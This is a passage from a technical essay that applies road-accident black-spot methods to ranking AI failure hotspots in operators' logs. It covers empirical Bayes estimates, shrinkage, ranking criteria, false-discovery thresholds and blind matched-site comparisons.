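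In Portugal, the EB forecasts were too high for every group of sections with more than two accidents, and the error tended to grow with the count. For sections with six accidents each, EB forecast a total of 205 accidents, and 122 occurred. On sections with three or more, accidents fell by 917, but the forecasts accounted for only 391 of that drop. An engineer who had repaired those sections and used EB to judge the result would have attributed the other 526 to the repairs, even if the repairs had no effect.

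EB was still more accurate than the recorded count in all 17 Portuguese groups and in 29 of 34 Norwegian ones, so Elvik recommends using it until there is a better method. Elvik could not explain the Portuguese result. A general change in road safety can't be the reason, because the forecasts in each country add up to almost exactly the number of accidents that occurred. (Elvik presumably scaled them to the later total, which is impossible for a real forecast.) Poor statistical fit isn't the reason either, because the negative binomial distribution fitted the Portuguese counts well and the Norwegian ones badly.

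Chance variation in one period is independent of chance variation in the next, so any covariance between sites' counts in the two periods must come from differences between sites that lasted. In the tables for Norway and California, this covariance was about 90% of what the first period's overdispersion implied, after allowing for the change in the total. In the table for Portugal it was only 58%, so a good part of the variation that EB treated as lasting differences between Portuguese roads had disappeared by the second period.

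The expected counts may have changed as traffic moved and authorities rebuilt roads. Or accidents may have come in bursts, which add variance within a single period that looks the same as a difference between sites. Repairs at the worst sections can't fully explain the result, because sections that began with no accidents went on to have 75% more than forecast.

Both causes are probably more common in AI systems than on roads, because models change and tools break so often. An operator can measure the problem by applying Elvik's method to two consecutive months of its own log. If only 58% of the differences persist, site A's record should have a weight of 0.43 in a forecast, not 0.75, which lowers its forecast for next month from 12.75 failures to about 9.9.

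A baseline model can also go out of date as a whole. Elvik cites a model of US road deaths by Partyka, which fitted the years 1960 to 1982 almost perfectly. By 1989 it predicted nearly 20,000 deaths too many, possibly because drink-driving had declined. The simplest precaution for an AI operator is to refit the baseline after every change of model or instructions. If there are too few failures since the change to refit the whole baseline, the operator can keep the old coefficients for the traits and re-estimate only the overall level, $a$. This assumes that the update affected all kinds of request about equally, which the operator can check against the next month's data.

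### Choosing the comparison group and the overdispersion

Hauer admits that choosing a comparison group takes judgement. Married men tend to have fewer accidents, but Ontario's records didn't include marital status, so the estimate for Smith depended on what a clerk had happened to collect. Anyone can think of another trait that sets a site apart from its comparison group. Hauer responds that relying only on a driver's accident record also takes judgement, because the analyst still has to decide whether last year's accidents are relevant to the driver this year.

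For AI sites, this judgement can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose site B handles requests in Welsh, and Welsh sites normally have three failures a month, not 0.5. If the baseline model includes language, site B's weight falls to 0.4 and its estimate rises from 1.2 to 3.6, but its excess, the EB estimate minus the baseline prediction, only falls from 0.7 to 0.6. With language in the model, poor performance in Welsh counts as normal, and only Welsh sites that are even worse stand out. Without it, estimates for small Welsh sites are pulled towards the English average and are too low. An operator who wants to know how Welsh speakers fare should estimate the language effect directly rather than expect it to show up as a hotspot.

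The standard model also uses one value of $\alpha$ for all sites. Hauer later argued that it should vary with the length of the road section, and the same reasoning applies to broad and narrow categories of AI use. Suppose site A is a broad category containing ten narrow ones, each with a prediction of 0.6 and an $\alpha$ of 0.5. If the narrow categories vary independently, their differences partly cancel, and the right $\alpha$ for the total is 0.05. The weight on the baseline becomes 0.77, and the estimate for site A falls from 12.75 to about 8.1. Neighbouring categories usually share some problems, so the right estimate would lie between these two. An operator who screens at two sizes, as Norway does, should fit a separate $\alpha$ for each.

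### Using the data twice, and full Bayesian models

Statisticians have a more basic objection, that the EB method uses each site's count twice, first to help fit the baseline model and then as the site's own record. Lord (2021), in lecture slides on crash modelling, notes that this breaks the rules of Bayesian inference, which allow each piece of data to be used only once.

This hardly matters with thousands of sites, because no ordinary site has much influence on the fit. It matters more when there are few sites or one is extreme, as the eight California segments show. A very bad site raises its own baseline prediction, which hides some of its excess, and also raises $\alpha$, which gives its count more weight in the formula. The remedy is to fit the model without that site before estimating its expected failures, which takes more computing but no new data.

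A related weakness is that EB ignores uncertainty in the fitted baseline. If the baseline predictions for sites A and B could each be wrong by 40% in either direction, site A's estimate would range from 10.9 to 13.7 and site B's from 0.78 to 1.56. Site B's standard deviation of 0.49 leaves out this uncertainty, and including it would raise the figure to about 0.6.

A full Bayesian model deals with both problems. It gives the coefficients and $\alpha$ probability distributions, fits everything together, and averages each site's estimate over all the plausible baselines. Carriquiry and Pawlovich (2004), in *From Empirical Bayes to Full Bayes*, show that EB is the special case in which the analyst treats the baseline as known exactly. They argue that a full model gives more realistic margins of error and may even be cheaper, because it doesn't require building a separate baseline model first.

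EB began as a shortcut for a calculation that 1980s computers couldn't do. According to Lord, other fields have largely dropped it now that computers can do the full calculation, but road safety has kept it. *Comparative Analysis of Empirical Bayes and Bayesian Hierarchical Models in Hotspot Identification* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2019) used four tests to compare EB, the full Bayesian model and simple crash rates for finding hotspots among road intersections. The full model did best in most cases, and hotspots chosen by crash rate were generally unreliable.

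EB is a reasonable place to start for an AI operator with many sites and a decent baseline. A product manager can check it in a spreadsheet, and its results probably differ from the full model's by less than the errors from grading or a badly chosen comparison group. The full model is worth the effort when there are only a few dozen sites, or when most are quiet like site B. But if it assumes that each site's expected count is fixed, it will fail as EB does when those counts change, so it also needs a term for change over time.

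### Shrinkage in AI evaluation

AI researchers have developed much the same method, which they call shrinkage, usually to estimate a model's accuracy for small groups of people or questions. A common version, the Fay–Herriot model from survey statistics, gives the prediction a weight of

$$w = \frac{d}{d + \sigma^2}$$

where $d$ is the variance due to chance in a group's own figure and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the real differences between groups. For Poisson counts, $d$ is $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ is $\alpha\mu^2$, which gives $1/(1+\alpha\mu)$ again. So results for one method are some guide to the other.

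Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on medical prediction models in *Model-based metrics*. They drew samples of up to 10,000 patients from a simulated population of five million, so they knew the true figure for every combination of age, sex, race and body mass index. In all six settings, at least one of their shrinkage models was more accurate than the groups' raw figures, and the gains were largest in the smallest groups. They found similar gains with real data on hospital readmissions.

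But a bad baseline made the estimates worse. When the simulated medical model's scores depended on combinations of traits, such as age and race together, the simplest shrinkage model had much larger errors than the raw figures, even for some of the larger groups. Miller and colleagues could detect this without knowing the right answers by checking how well each shrinkage model predicted held-out data. They recommend using the raw figures if no model passes this check. Their margins of error were also slightly too narrow.

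A company that sells one AI model to many customers can also pool information across them. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) built each group's prediction from separate effects for traits such as age and sex, plus a smaller effect for each combination, and used results from other customers to set the starting point. One test used a model that predicts income from US census data, trained on Californians and evaluated in 50 other states and territories, each treated as a customer. With a tenth of the data, the method typically halved the error of the raw group figures, though it did worse than them in two of the 50. On 20 speech recognition tasks, it cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Adding data from even one other customer improved the estimates.

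Most of the improvement came from the overall average and the separate traits, and adding combinations of traits helped little more. This is encouraging for a system with 20 topics, ten languages and five tools, which has 1,000 combinations but only 35 separate effects to estimate. But Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage makes groups look more alike than they are and can make a model look fairer than it is. They advise looking at the margins of error as well as the estimates.

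A grader's scores can also serve as the baseline. Kawano and colleagues had a small language model guess how satisfied each chatbot user was. Its guesses had a correlation of only 0.40 with users' own ratings of individual responses, but the correlation between the averages for the 63 domains was 0.93. In the domains with the noisiest averages, using these scores together with simple facts such as response length cut the average width of the 95% intervals (ranges that should contain the true average 95% of the time) from 15 points to 7 on a 100-point scale. Those domains also had the lowest satisfaction, so an operator would most want better estimates there.

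The same study shows that relying too heavily on a weak predictor can make estimates worse. On benchmark questions, Kawano and colleagues used an older model's answers to correct the raw accuracy figures. Applying the correction at full strength raised the typical error from 8.2 to 10.6 percentage points. When they instead estimated from the data how much of the correction to apply, the error was 8.0 points. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) automates the choice of how much to rely on the predictor and then how strongly to shrink each group's estimate.

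None of these studies estimated failure counts from a live log, where the counts may be less certain than the Poisson distribution implies. In the earlier grading example, a person who read 200 flags estimated 90 real failures, give or take 21. If the baseline prediction there were 60 and $\alpha$ were 0.5, the standard formula would give the baseline a weight of only 0.03. Checking only a sample of the flags adds a variance of $21^2$, or 441, to the chance variance of 60. Using the total of 501 as $d$ raises the weight to 0.22 and lowers the estimate from 89 to about 83. The correction would be larger at sites with fewer checked flags.

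Shrinkage can't correct a biased sample. Kawano and colleagues sampled ratings so that responses users had rejected were about twice as likely to be included, much as complaints overrepresent bad conversations. The estimated satisfaction was too low, and larger samples only narrowed the margins of error around the wrong value, so the true value fell outside them more often. An operator should therefore estimate expected counts from all graded traffic or a random sample of it, and use complaints only to diagnose what went wrong.

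## Ranking sites and choosing a threshold

An operator with an EB estimate for every site still has to decide where to send its engineers first. It could rank the sites by expected failures, but there are several other ranking methods, and they don't all put even the two AI sites from the previous section in the same order. Site A had a baseline prediction of 6 failures and recorded 15, while site B had a baseline prediction of 0.5 and recorded 4.

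| Ranking criterion | Site A | Site B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB estimate | 12.75 | 1.2 | A |
| Excess (EB estimate minus baseline) | 6.75 | 0.7 | A |
| Ratio of EB estimate to baseline | 2.1 | 2.4 | B |
| Probability that the expected count is more than twice the baseline | 0.57 | 0.62 | B |
| Expected cost, if a failure costs $10 at A and $200 at B | $128 | $240 | B |

Simple failure rates are missing from the table because they favour quiet sites.

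The probabilities come from the gamma distribution that EB gives for each site's expected count. *High Risk Crash Analysis* (Washington and Cheng, 2005) describes a rule of this kind, which flags a site if its expected count is likely enough to exceed an acceptable limit. The ranking depends on the limit. A ranks first at 1.5 times the baseline, with a probability of 0.90 against 0.82 for B. B ranks first at twice the baseline and at three times, where its probability is 0.24 against 0.06 for A. B's expected count is more uncertain relative to its size, so an extreme value is more plausible. The operator should fix the multiple before looking at the results.

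The ratio and the probability measure how unusual a site is, which is a poor guide to how many failures a repair would prevent. A repair that halved the failures would prevent about six a month at A and fewer than one at B. B should come first only if its repair costs less than about a tenth as much as A's, or if its failures do more than about ten times as much harm. Anthropic has faced a similar choice between a domain with a high failure rate and one with a high number of failures.

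Ranking by EB estimate and ranking by excess put A and B in the same order, but they can place busy sites very differently. Suppose site C was predicted to have 40 failures and had 38. With the same overdispersion, its EB estimate is 38.1, which puts it far ahead of A even though it had slightly fewer failures than predicted. Its excess is −1.9, which puts it last. An operator who sorts by EB estimate will find the sites with the most failures, some of which won't be hotspots.

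### Sites with promise

In 2004 Hauer and colleagues argued that this may not matter. As Elvik describes their argument, the best ranking starts with the sites where a repair is most cost-effective, which they called "sites with promise". But nobody knows what a repair will cost until an engineer has studied the site, and engineers only study sites that already rank high.

To get around this, Hauer and colleagues ranked sites by five criteria, then made detailed engineering studies of 22 that ranked high on two of them, the EB estimate and a severity-weighted version of it. After costing the repairs, they checked which criteria would have led an agency to the best-value repairs first, and the same two did best. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the 22 sites came from the lists those two criteria had produced, and the study did not cost repairs at sites that ranked high only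 by excess.

Hauer and colleagues rejected excess because an effective repair is likely to reduce all of a site's accidents, including those that are normal for its type. Elvik agrees that a lower speed limit does this. But a guard rail on a bend stops cars from leaving the road and may do nothing about rear-end collisions there. AI repairs differ in the same way. Sending all of a category's requests to a stronger model could reduce every kind of failure in it, while correcting one wrong instruction about refunds prevents only the failures that instruction causes.

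Norway uses a compromise. For each black spot, the road authority estimates the yearly cost of accidents, using average costs for each type of accident, and subtracts 80% of the normal cost for a similar site. This assumes that a repair can remove the whole excess and a fifth of the normal accidents. The result is also a rough upper limit on what a repair is worth. If every failure cost the same, the formula applied to EB estimates would give 8.0 for site A, 6.1 for site C and 0.8 for site B. Elvik cautions that the Norwegian calculation uses recorded counts, so it may not correct enough for regression to the mean.

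A later study, *Evaluation of Four Network Screening Performance Measures* (Gross, Harmon and colleagues, 2016), followed four rankings through to costed repairs. It took the top 20 New Hampshire intersections by each of four criteria and dropped four that appeared on every list, leaving 35 different intersections. Three experienced safety auditors then examined the crash records and street-level images for each intersection and proposed repairs, without knowing which criterion had selected it. The state's transport department checked the proposals.

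| Ranking criterion | Estimated benefit | Cost of repairs | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess | $22.0 million | $3.9 million | 5.66 |
| Recorded count | $17.9 million | $2.7 million | 6.65 |
| EB estimate | $15.7 million | $2.2 million | 7.08 |
| Crash rate | $8.1 million | $3.4 million | 2.39 |

Sorting by EB estimate gave the best return per dollar, as Hauer and colleagues would have predicted, but sorting by excess gave the largest total benefit. Repairing the sites on the excess list instead of those on the EB list would cost $1.7 million more and bring $6.3 million more in benefits, so an agency that could afford it should probably do so. However, the result depends on very few places, since three intersections that appeared only on the excess list account for a third of that list's benefit. Gross and colleagues also calculated benefits from recorded crashes rather than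 EB estimates, so regression to the mean inflates all four figures.

Ranking by crash rate worked badly. Intersections on the rate list had about a fifth of the traffic of those on the EB list. One of them qualified because of a single crash, which the auditors found had happened somewhere else.

The raw count did surprisingly well, producing almost the same list as EB. Four intersections were on every list, and of the other 16 on the EB list, 14 were also on the count list. This is reassuring because guidance from the FHWA, the US federal highway agency, still presents the raw count as a basic screening method. An AI operator without a baseline model could reasonably start with counts and move to EB later.

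### Which rankings hold up over time

Elvik compared criteria on a much larger scale, using 19,623 one-kilometre sections of Norwegian road. For each criterion, Elvik listed the worst sections in 1997–2000 and again in 2001–2004. A section on both lists counted as a correct positive, one on only the first list as a false positive, and one on only the second as a false negative. Sensitivity here is the share of the second list that was also on the first.

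| Ranking criterion | Sensitivity, worst 1% | Worst 2.5% | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB estimate | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Recorded count | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| High count and above-average rate | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Contribution of local factors | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Accident rate | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Specificity was at least 0.95 for every criterion. That isn't impressive, since a list of 1% of sections drawn at random would score 0.99.

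The results were less clear on 3,407 sections of Portuguese road. EB did best for the worst 5%. For the worst 2.5%, the recorded count tied for first with the combination of count and rate. For the worst 1%, the accident rate did best, though it had done badly in Norway. Elvik suggests that dangerous Portuguese roads have high and stable accident rates. Still, EB did best in four of the six comparisons across the two countries.

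This test judges each criterion against its own later list, which is a serious weakness. A useless criterion, such as alphabetical order, would have a sensitivity of 1.0. The EB estimate is partly a prediction from traffic, speed limit and number of lanes, and some of its consistency comes from the fact that these change slowly. The contribution of local factors, which is close to the excess, leaves out this stable part. Elvik thinks this criterion did badly because local risk factors may shift over time. That could be true, but the criterion would probably have scored lower than EB even if they didn't.

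*Comparative Analysis of the Effectiveness of Three Proposed Network Screening Methods* (2026) tested three simplified methods on 1,495 miles of rural road in Oregon. A formula that predicts a segment's EB estimate from its length, traffic, bends, driveways and roadside objects was the most consistent from one period to the next. It doesn't use the segment's own crashes, so it would rank a segment the same whether it had no crashes or twenty.

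Adding up the later crashes at the sites each method picked is a fairer test. *Comparative Evaluation of Crash Hotspot Identification Methods* (Khattak, De Backer and colleagues, 2024) compared EB with excess using both kinds of test. With one of its two baseline models, nine of the sites in EB's worst 2.5% stayed on its list in later periods, against five for excess, an advantage of 80%. But the sites chosen by EB had 172 later crashes, against 153 for those chosen by excess, an advantage of only 12%. For injury crashes, the sites chosen by excess had more later crashes, 82 against 64, although EB's list was still slightly more consistent. Much of EB's lead over excess on Elvik's test therefore probably comes from how the test measures performance. Even the count of later crashes somewhat favours EB, since excess isn't designed to find the sites with the most crashes.

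### Simulations with known answers

Nobody knows which sites on real roads are truly dangerous, so Washington and Cheng simulated crashes. They fitted gamma distributions to crash counts at intersections in six Arizona counties, drew true means for 1,000 sites from each distribution, and generated 30 periods of random crashes at every site. They counted the sites with the highest 10%, 5% or 1% of true means as hazardous, then compared how often simple ranking, a confidence-interval rule and EB misclassified a site. They recommended adding EB to Arizona's screening software.

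But the simulated EB analyst had more information than a real one would. Washington and Cheng used each site's own 30 periods of data as its comparison group, so they tested EB with a baseline close to the site's true mean. Their false-negative percentages are also easy to misread, because they are the number of missed hazardous sites divided by the number of safe sites. If 10 of 1,000 sites were hazardous and a method missed all 10, its false-negative percentage would be only about 1%.

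Without a baseline model, EB can't improve the ranking. If every site has the same prediction and weight, the EB estimate rises with the recorded count, so ranking by either gives the same order. EB still gives better estimates, but the operator would send its engineers to the same sites.

The Oregon paper summarises an Italian simulation in which researchers also decided beforehand which sites were hazardous. Ranking by EB estimates or by excess identified those sites more reliably than ranking by counts or rates. No published study appears to have made this comparison on a log of AI failures. Judging by the road studies, an AI operator should avoid simple rates, and should use EB estimates if its repairs will reduce all of a site's failures, or excess if they will reduce only the abnormal ones.

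### Where to cut the list

Any threshold involves a trade-off between missing hotspots and investigating ordinary sites. The trade-off is steep in Elvik's simulated population of 1,000 sites, where 50 are true black spots with an expected count of four accidents each, and the analyst sees only the recorded counts.

| Accidents needed to flag a site | Sites flagged | True black spots found | False ones | Extra false sites for each extra true one |
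|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19 | 10 | 9 | |
| 5 | 37 | 18 | 19 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 66 | 28 | 38 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 105 | 38 | 67 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 172 | 45 | 127 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 364 | 49 | 315 | 47 |

A cut-off of four accidents, the expected count at a true black spot, has a sensitivity of only 0.56 and a specificity of 0.96. Even flagging every site with at least one accident misses one black spot that had none by chance.

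Elvik calls a cut-off optimal if it gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Here that cut-off is two accidents. Finding one more of the 50 black spots raises sensitivity by 1/50, while flagging one more of the 950 other sites lowers specificity by 1/950. Maximising the sum therefore means accepting up to 19 wasted investigations to find one more black spot. Elvik recognises that investigating 172 sites, 127 of them false positives, may be too much work in practice.

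An operator can use the last column to choose a cut-off that suits its own costs. Suppose a wasted investigation costs $1,000 and finding a real hotspot is worth $5,000 after subtracting the cost of investigating it. Lowering the cut-off from four to three wastes 2.9 investigations, or $2,900, for each extra hotspot, so it is worthwhile. Lowering it again to two wastes 8.6, or $8,600, so it is not. Washington and Cheng consider missed sites the worse mistake, because an agency that overlooks a dangerous junction loses a chance to prevent injuries. Missed hotspots would also be the worse mistake for an AI agent that can delete customers' data, but are unlikely to be for one that sometimes writes a clumsy summary.

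The distinction between true and false black spots is also stricter than it seems. Of the 38 false black spots at a cut-off of four, 36 have an expected count of three, nearly four times the population average, so an engineer who visited them would often find something worth fixing.

### Screening thousands of sites at once

An AI operator can have 5,000 sites, far more than an engineer could check by hand. Suppose 4,950 have an expected count of two failures a month and 50 are hotspots with an expected count of eight. The conventional 5% test flags a site if an ordinary one would have less than a 5% chance of recording at least that many failures, which here means six or more. The test flags about 40 of the hotspots, but also about 82 ordinary sites.

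The traditional remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This makes even one false flag unlikely, but it raises the cut-off to 11 failures and finds only nine hotspots. That is much too strict for an operator that can tolerate a few wasted investigations.

In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of flagged sites that are false. Their procedure has four steps:

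1. For each site, calculate the p-value, here the probability that an ordinary site with the same baseline would record at least as many failures.
2. Sort the $N$ sites from the smallest p-value to the largest.
3. Choose an acceptable share of false flags, $q$, and find the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{N}\,q$$

4. Flag the first $k$ sites.

In the example, about 33 sites would record eight or more failures, and chance alone would produce about 5.5 such sites out of 5,000. Chance would then account for about 17% of the flagged sites, which is too many if $q$ is 10%. About 21 or 22 sites would record nine or more failures, and chance would produce about 1.2 of these, or 6%, so the cut-off is nine.

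| Rule | Failures needed | Hotspots found (of 50) | Ordinary sites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% test at each site | 6 | 40 | 82 |
| False discovery limit of 20% | 8 | 27 | 5 |
| False discovery limit of 10% | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| Bonferroni correction | 11 | 9 | 0 |

These figures assume that ordinary sites all match their baseline exactly. Real sites don't, so with enough data nearly every site would fail a test of whether it equals its baseline. It is more useful to test whether a site exceeds its baseline by enough to matter.

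The operator can use the EB probabilities to answer that question and to limit false discoveries. If a site has a 0.9 probability of exceeding twice its baseline, there is a 0.1 chance that flagging it is a mistake. The operator lists sites from the highest probability down, stopping before the average chance of a mistake exceeds a chosen limit. Suppose the six highest probabilities are 0.99, 0.97, 0.90, 0.80, 0.62 (site B) and 0.57 (site A). The first four sites have an average chance of a mistake of 8.5%. Adding B raises it to 14%, and adding A raises it to 19%. With a limit of 10%, neither A nor B would make the list.

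These probabilities are accurate only if the model is. They would have been too high on the Portuguese roads where EB forecast too many accidents. An operator can check them against next month's counts. If most sites with a probability of about 0.9 fall back to normal, the limit isn't preventing false alarms.

Repeated screening makes the problem worse, because each round gives every site another chance to record a high count by luck. An ordinary site that averages two failures a month has a 1.7% chance of recording six or more in a given month, but an 18% chance of doing so at least once in a year. In 1993 work cited by Washington and Cheng, Hauer and colleagues studied rules that flag a site or driver after a set number of accidents within a set time. They found a severe problem with false positives, and the rules became less useful the longer they ran. A monthly screening programme should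 therefore base each estimate on all the comparable months so far, rather than treat one bad month as a new discovery.

### Letting capacity set the cut-off

In practice, the length of the list often depends on how many engineers are available. Washington and Cheng chose their thresholds with this in mind. A local government with 75 signal-controlled intersections might have the money to fix seven, so it selects roughly the top 10%.

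An AI operator that can investigate 20 sites a month could likewise take the top 20. But a quota fills up even in a month with nothing to find, so the operator also needs a minimum standard. It could first discard every site with less than, say, a 0.5 probability of exceeding twice its baseline, then rank the rest by excess multiplied by the average cost of a failure, and investigate as many as it has time for. Sites A and B would both pass, and B would rank first, with an excess cost of $140 against $68, because its failures cost much more.

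The operator can also use the chosen sites' average probability of being hotspots to estimate how many are not. If the average is 0.7 for a list of 20, about six will probably turn out not to be hotspots. It is worth telling the engineers this beforehand, since they may otherwise feel obliged to find something wrong at every site.

Elvik also recommends setting a minimum number of recorded accidents, because engineers need accidents to analyse. Site B's four failures may be too few to show a pattern. The operator could keep B on a watch list until it has more, unless the failures are serious enough to investigate one at a time.

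## Telling real hotspots from chance ones

A list of 20 flagged sites may include half a dozen ordinary ones, and further analysis of the same counts won't show which they are. Road authorities have traditionally left that question to the engineers who read the accident reports and visit each site. But those engineers know the site was flagged, which can bias them toward finding something wrong with it.

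In 1982 the Swedish researchers Brüde and Larsson, quoted by Elvik, warned that it "is nearly always possible to point out some deficiency", particularly once people know that a site has had many accidents. Most junctions have a worn marking or a badly placed sign, and some junctions with the same defect have no accidents. A defect is therefore weak evidence unless someone has also checked for it at sites without accidents.

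AI engineers are in the same position. Suppose a manager tells an engineer that refund requests in Spanish fail unusually often. The engineer reads the model's instructions, finds an ambiguous sentence about refunds and blames it. Nobody asked the engineer about refund requests in Italian, which fail no more often than usual even though the same sentence may apply to them.

If investigation did weed out sites whose high counts were due to chance, the remaining sites should regress less towards the mean. Jarrett, Abbess and Wright tested this in the conference volume *Models for Evaluation* (Bruhning, Ernst and colleagues, 1988), using data on about 160 London sites. Engineers had chosen these sites for treatment, presumably because they had a consistent pattern of accidents as well as a high count. The authorities had then deferred or abandoned the work, so repairs could not explain any later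 fall in accidents.

For these sites, and for junctions in Westminster generally, they fitted a line to predict a site's later count from its earlier one. The slope would be 1 if the differences between sites lasted in full and 0 if they were all due to chance. It was 0.83 for the chosen sites, after a correction for the general trend, and 0.86 for the Westminster junctions, so the engineers' selection made no visible difference to the slope.

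The comparison is rough, since Westminster may differ from the 16 boroughs where the chosen sites were. But the counts covered three years at the chosen sites and only one in Westminster. Chance affects longer counts less, so the chosen sites should have had the higher slope even if the engineers had no skill.

In *Injury Severity Based Black Spot Identification* (2007), Sørensen and Pedersen studied eight flagged road sections in Denmark using accident records and inspections, and judged five to be true black spots. Although they had ten years of records and the highest-ranked sections averaged about 13 accidents each, they thought there were too few accidents for a reliable diagnosis. All eight sections had been flagged, so the inspectors had no safe section to compare them with.

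### When one type of failure dominates

The traditional sign of a true black spot is a dominant accident type. If most of the accidents on a bend involve cars leaving the road, something about the bend is probably the cause. Elvik tested this sign on 700 one-kilometre sections of Norwegian road, each with at least four injury accidents in four years. A section had a dominant type if at least 60% of its accidents were of one kind, such as rear-end collisions. Elvik then looked at the next four years.

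| Sections | Number | Accidents per section, first period | Accidents per section, second period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a dominant type | 292 | 6.94 | 5.39 | −22% |
| Without a dominant type | 408 | 6.74 | 5.00 | −26% |
| Mostly rear-end collisions | 172 | 8.13 | 6.84 | −16% |
| Mostly cars leaving the road | 76 | 4.96 | 2.47 | −50% |
| Mostly intersection accidents | 33 | 5.73 | 4.97 | −13% |

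The gap between 22% and 26% is very small. In Elvik's simulated population, where the true black spots are known, a cut-off of four accidents gives an expected fall of 24% at true black spots and 41% at false ones. Real roads won't match those figures exactly, but a sign that separated true from false black spots at all well should have produced a much wider gap.

Elvik calculated that chance alone would produce about 138 of the 292 dominant patterns. Common accident types dominate by luck more easily than rare ones. Cars leaving the road made up 36% of all accidents on the network, so a section with four accidents has about a 14% chance of having three or more of that type. For pedestrian accidents, which made up 5%, the chance is about 1 in 2,000. This probably helps explain why the sections where cars mostly left the road regressed by half, though those sections also had fewer accidents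 to begin with.

That leaves roughly 150 sections where the pattern was probably real, but a real pattern can still be normal for that type of road. On a forest road with few junctions and no pedestrians, most accidents will involve cars leaving the road, even if the road is safe. Similarly, an AI site where the agent only looks up orders will mostly have lookup failures. An operator should therefore compare a site's mix of failures with the mix at similar sites rather than the whole log.

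A chance pattern can also make a useless repair seem to have reduced the accidents it targeted. Elvik describes a 1988 argument by Danielsson that engineers who see, for example, four accidents of type A and one of type B at a site will be tempted to install something that prevents type A. If the four were mostly due to chance, type A will then fall more than the other types, whatever the engineers installed.

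### Testing a pattern against chance

A binomial test at least shows how surprising a pattern is. It treats each accident as either of the suspected type or of any other type, with a fixed probability of each. In Elvik's invented example, a site had eight accidents, and five of them involved pedestrians. At similar sites, one in eight would. The probability of five or more is

$$P(X \ge 5) = \sum_{k=5}^{8} \binom{8}{k}\left(\frac{1}{8}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{7}{8}\right)^{8-k} \approx 0.0012$$

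or about 1 in 800. Elvik gives 0.0011, which is the probability of exactly five. The difference is trivial here but not for weaker patterns. Two of the eight accidents involved trucks, where one would be normal. The probability of exactly two is 0.20, but the probability of two or more, which is the relevant one, is 0.26.

The figure of 0.0012 applies only if the analyst chose to look at pedestrian accidents before seeing the data. Suppose an AI operator sorts failures into eight equally common types and looks for any type that stands out. At a site with eight failures, the chance that some type accounts for five or more is eight times 0.0012, or about 1%. At a site with four failures, the chance that some type accounts for three or more is almost 6%. Among 200 such sites, about 11 would seem to show a clear pattern by chance.

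Combinations of features are even easier to over-interpret. Three of the eight accidents in Elvik's example involved a pedestrian, a wet road and alcohol. Elvik calculates that a random sample of eight would contain 0.03 such accidents on average, so the combination is 96 times as common as expected. But this figure is right only if the three features are unrelated, and drunk people are probably more likely to be walking than driving. The analyst also chose the combination after seeing that it was common.

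The binomial test needs one label per failure, but AI logs rarely include these labels. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read complete session logs and gave each failed session a primary failure mode, the one whose prevention would have improved the outcome most. It put two incidents in the same mode if one concrete measure could have detected or prevented both. This definition is useful for diagnosis because a dominant mode suggests a repair. The researchers fixed their list of modes before running any statistics, as an operator should.

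Even a very small probability does not confirm the cause. The analyst noticed the pattern because it was extreme in these eight accidents, so testing it on the same eight is bound to give a small probability. Elvik therefore treats every finding from the accident records as a hypothesis that needs other evidence. An AI operator with a busy site can test the hypothesis on next month's failures, whereas a road engineer could wait five years for more accidents.

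### Comparing matched sites blind

Elvik (2006), in *New approach to accident analysis for hazardous road locations*, proposed a test that doesn't require waiting for more accidents:

1. Use the accident records to draw up a short list of suspected risk factors.
2. Find a safer-than-average site that closely matches the suspect one on everything in the baseline model, such as traffic, speed limit and number of lanes.
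3. Send inspectors to measure the listed factors at both sites, without telling them which site has the bad record.
4. Reveal the records and compare.

In Elvik's illustration, the suspect site from the pedestrian example has a wet-road friction of 0.25 and five things that block drivers' view, while its safe match has a friction of 0.48 and two such obstructions. These differences support the hypothesis. The suspect site also has 2,500 pedestrians crossing each day, compared with 1,000 at the match. This is partly a difference in exposure, which suggests that the baseline model should have included pedestrian volume. A second suspect site had seven accidents with no clear pattern, and it hardly differs from its match on any factor.

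Elvik distinguishes four cases, according to the results of the two stages.

| Pattern in the accidents | Comparison with the safe site | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Suspected factors are worse at the suspect site | Probably a true black spot |
| Clear | No difference | Inconclusive |
| None | General factors, such as speed and friction, are worse at the suspect site | Probably a true black spot |
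| None | No difference | Probably a false black spot |

In the second row, the suspected factors turn out to be the same at both sites. Elvik would rather leave such a case open than try other factors until one differs. If an analyst tests 20 irrelevant factors and each has a 5% chance of looking important, the chance that at least one will is 64%.

This design is sensible, but Elvik illustrated it only with simulated data, so there is no evidence yet that it sorts real sites better than the old method. It also has two weaknesses that an operator can fix. A site with no recorded accidents may just have been lucky, so it is better to choose the safe site by its EB estimate. And if the suspect site is compared with only one safe site, it will be worse on any given measurement about half the time by luck. Comparing it with five matched safe sites lowers the chance that it is the worst by luck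 to one in six.

For an AI system, reviewers can read transcripts from the hotspot and a matched safe site without knowing which site each came from. The sites should match on exposure, broad topic, language, typical length and tools, except for any trait suspected as a cause. One person reads the hotspot's failures and lists a few suspected causes. Another draws 50 random transcripts from each site, removes the site labels and shuffles them. The reviewers then mark which suspected causes are present in each transcript.

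Road inspectors see the junction but not the crashes. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is to cut each transcript off just before the AI's answer, so that reviewers see what the AI had to work with but not whether it failed. Reviewers will often be able to tell the two sites apart by subject, which does no harm as long as they don't know which one is the suspected hotspot. A language model can also do the reviewing, and is easy to keep blind if the operator starts a new session for each transcript.

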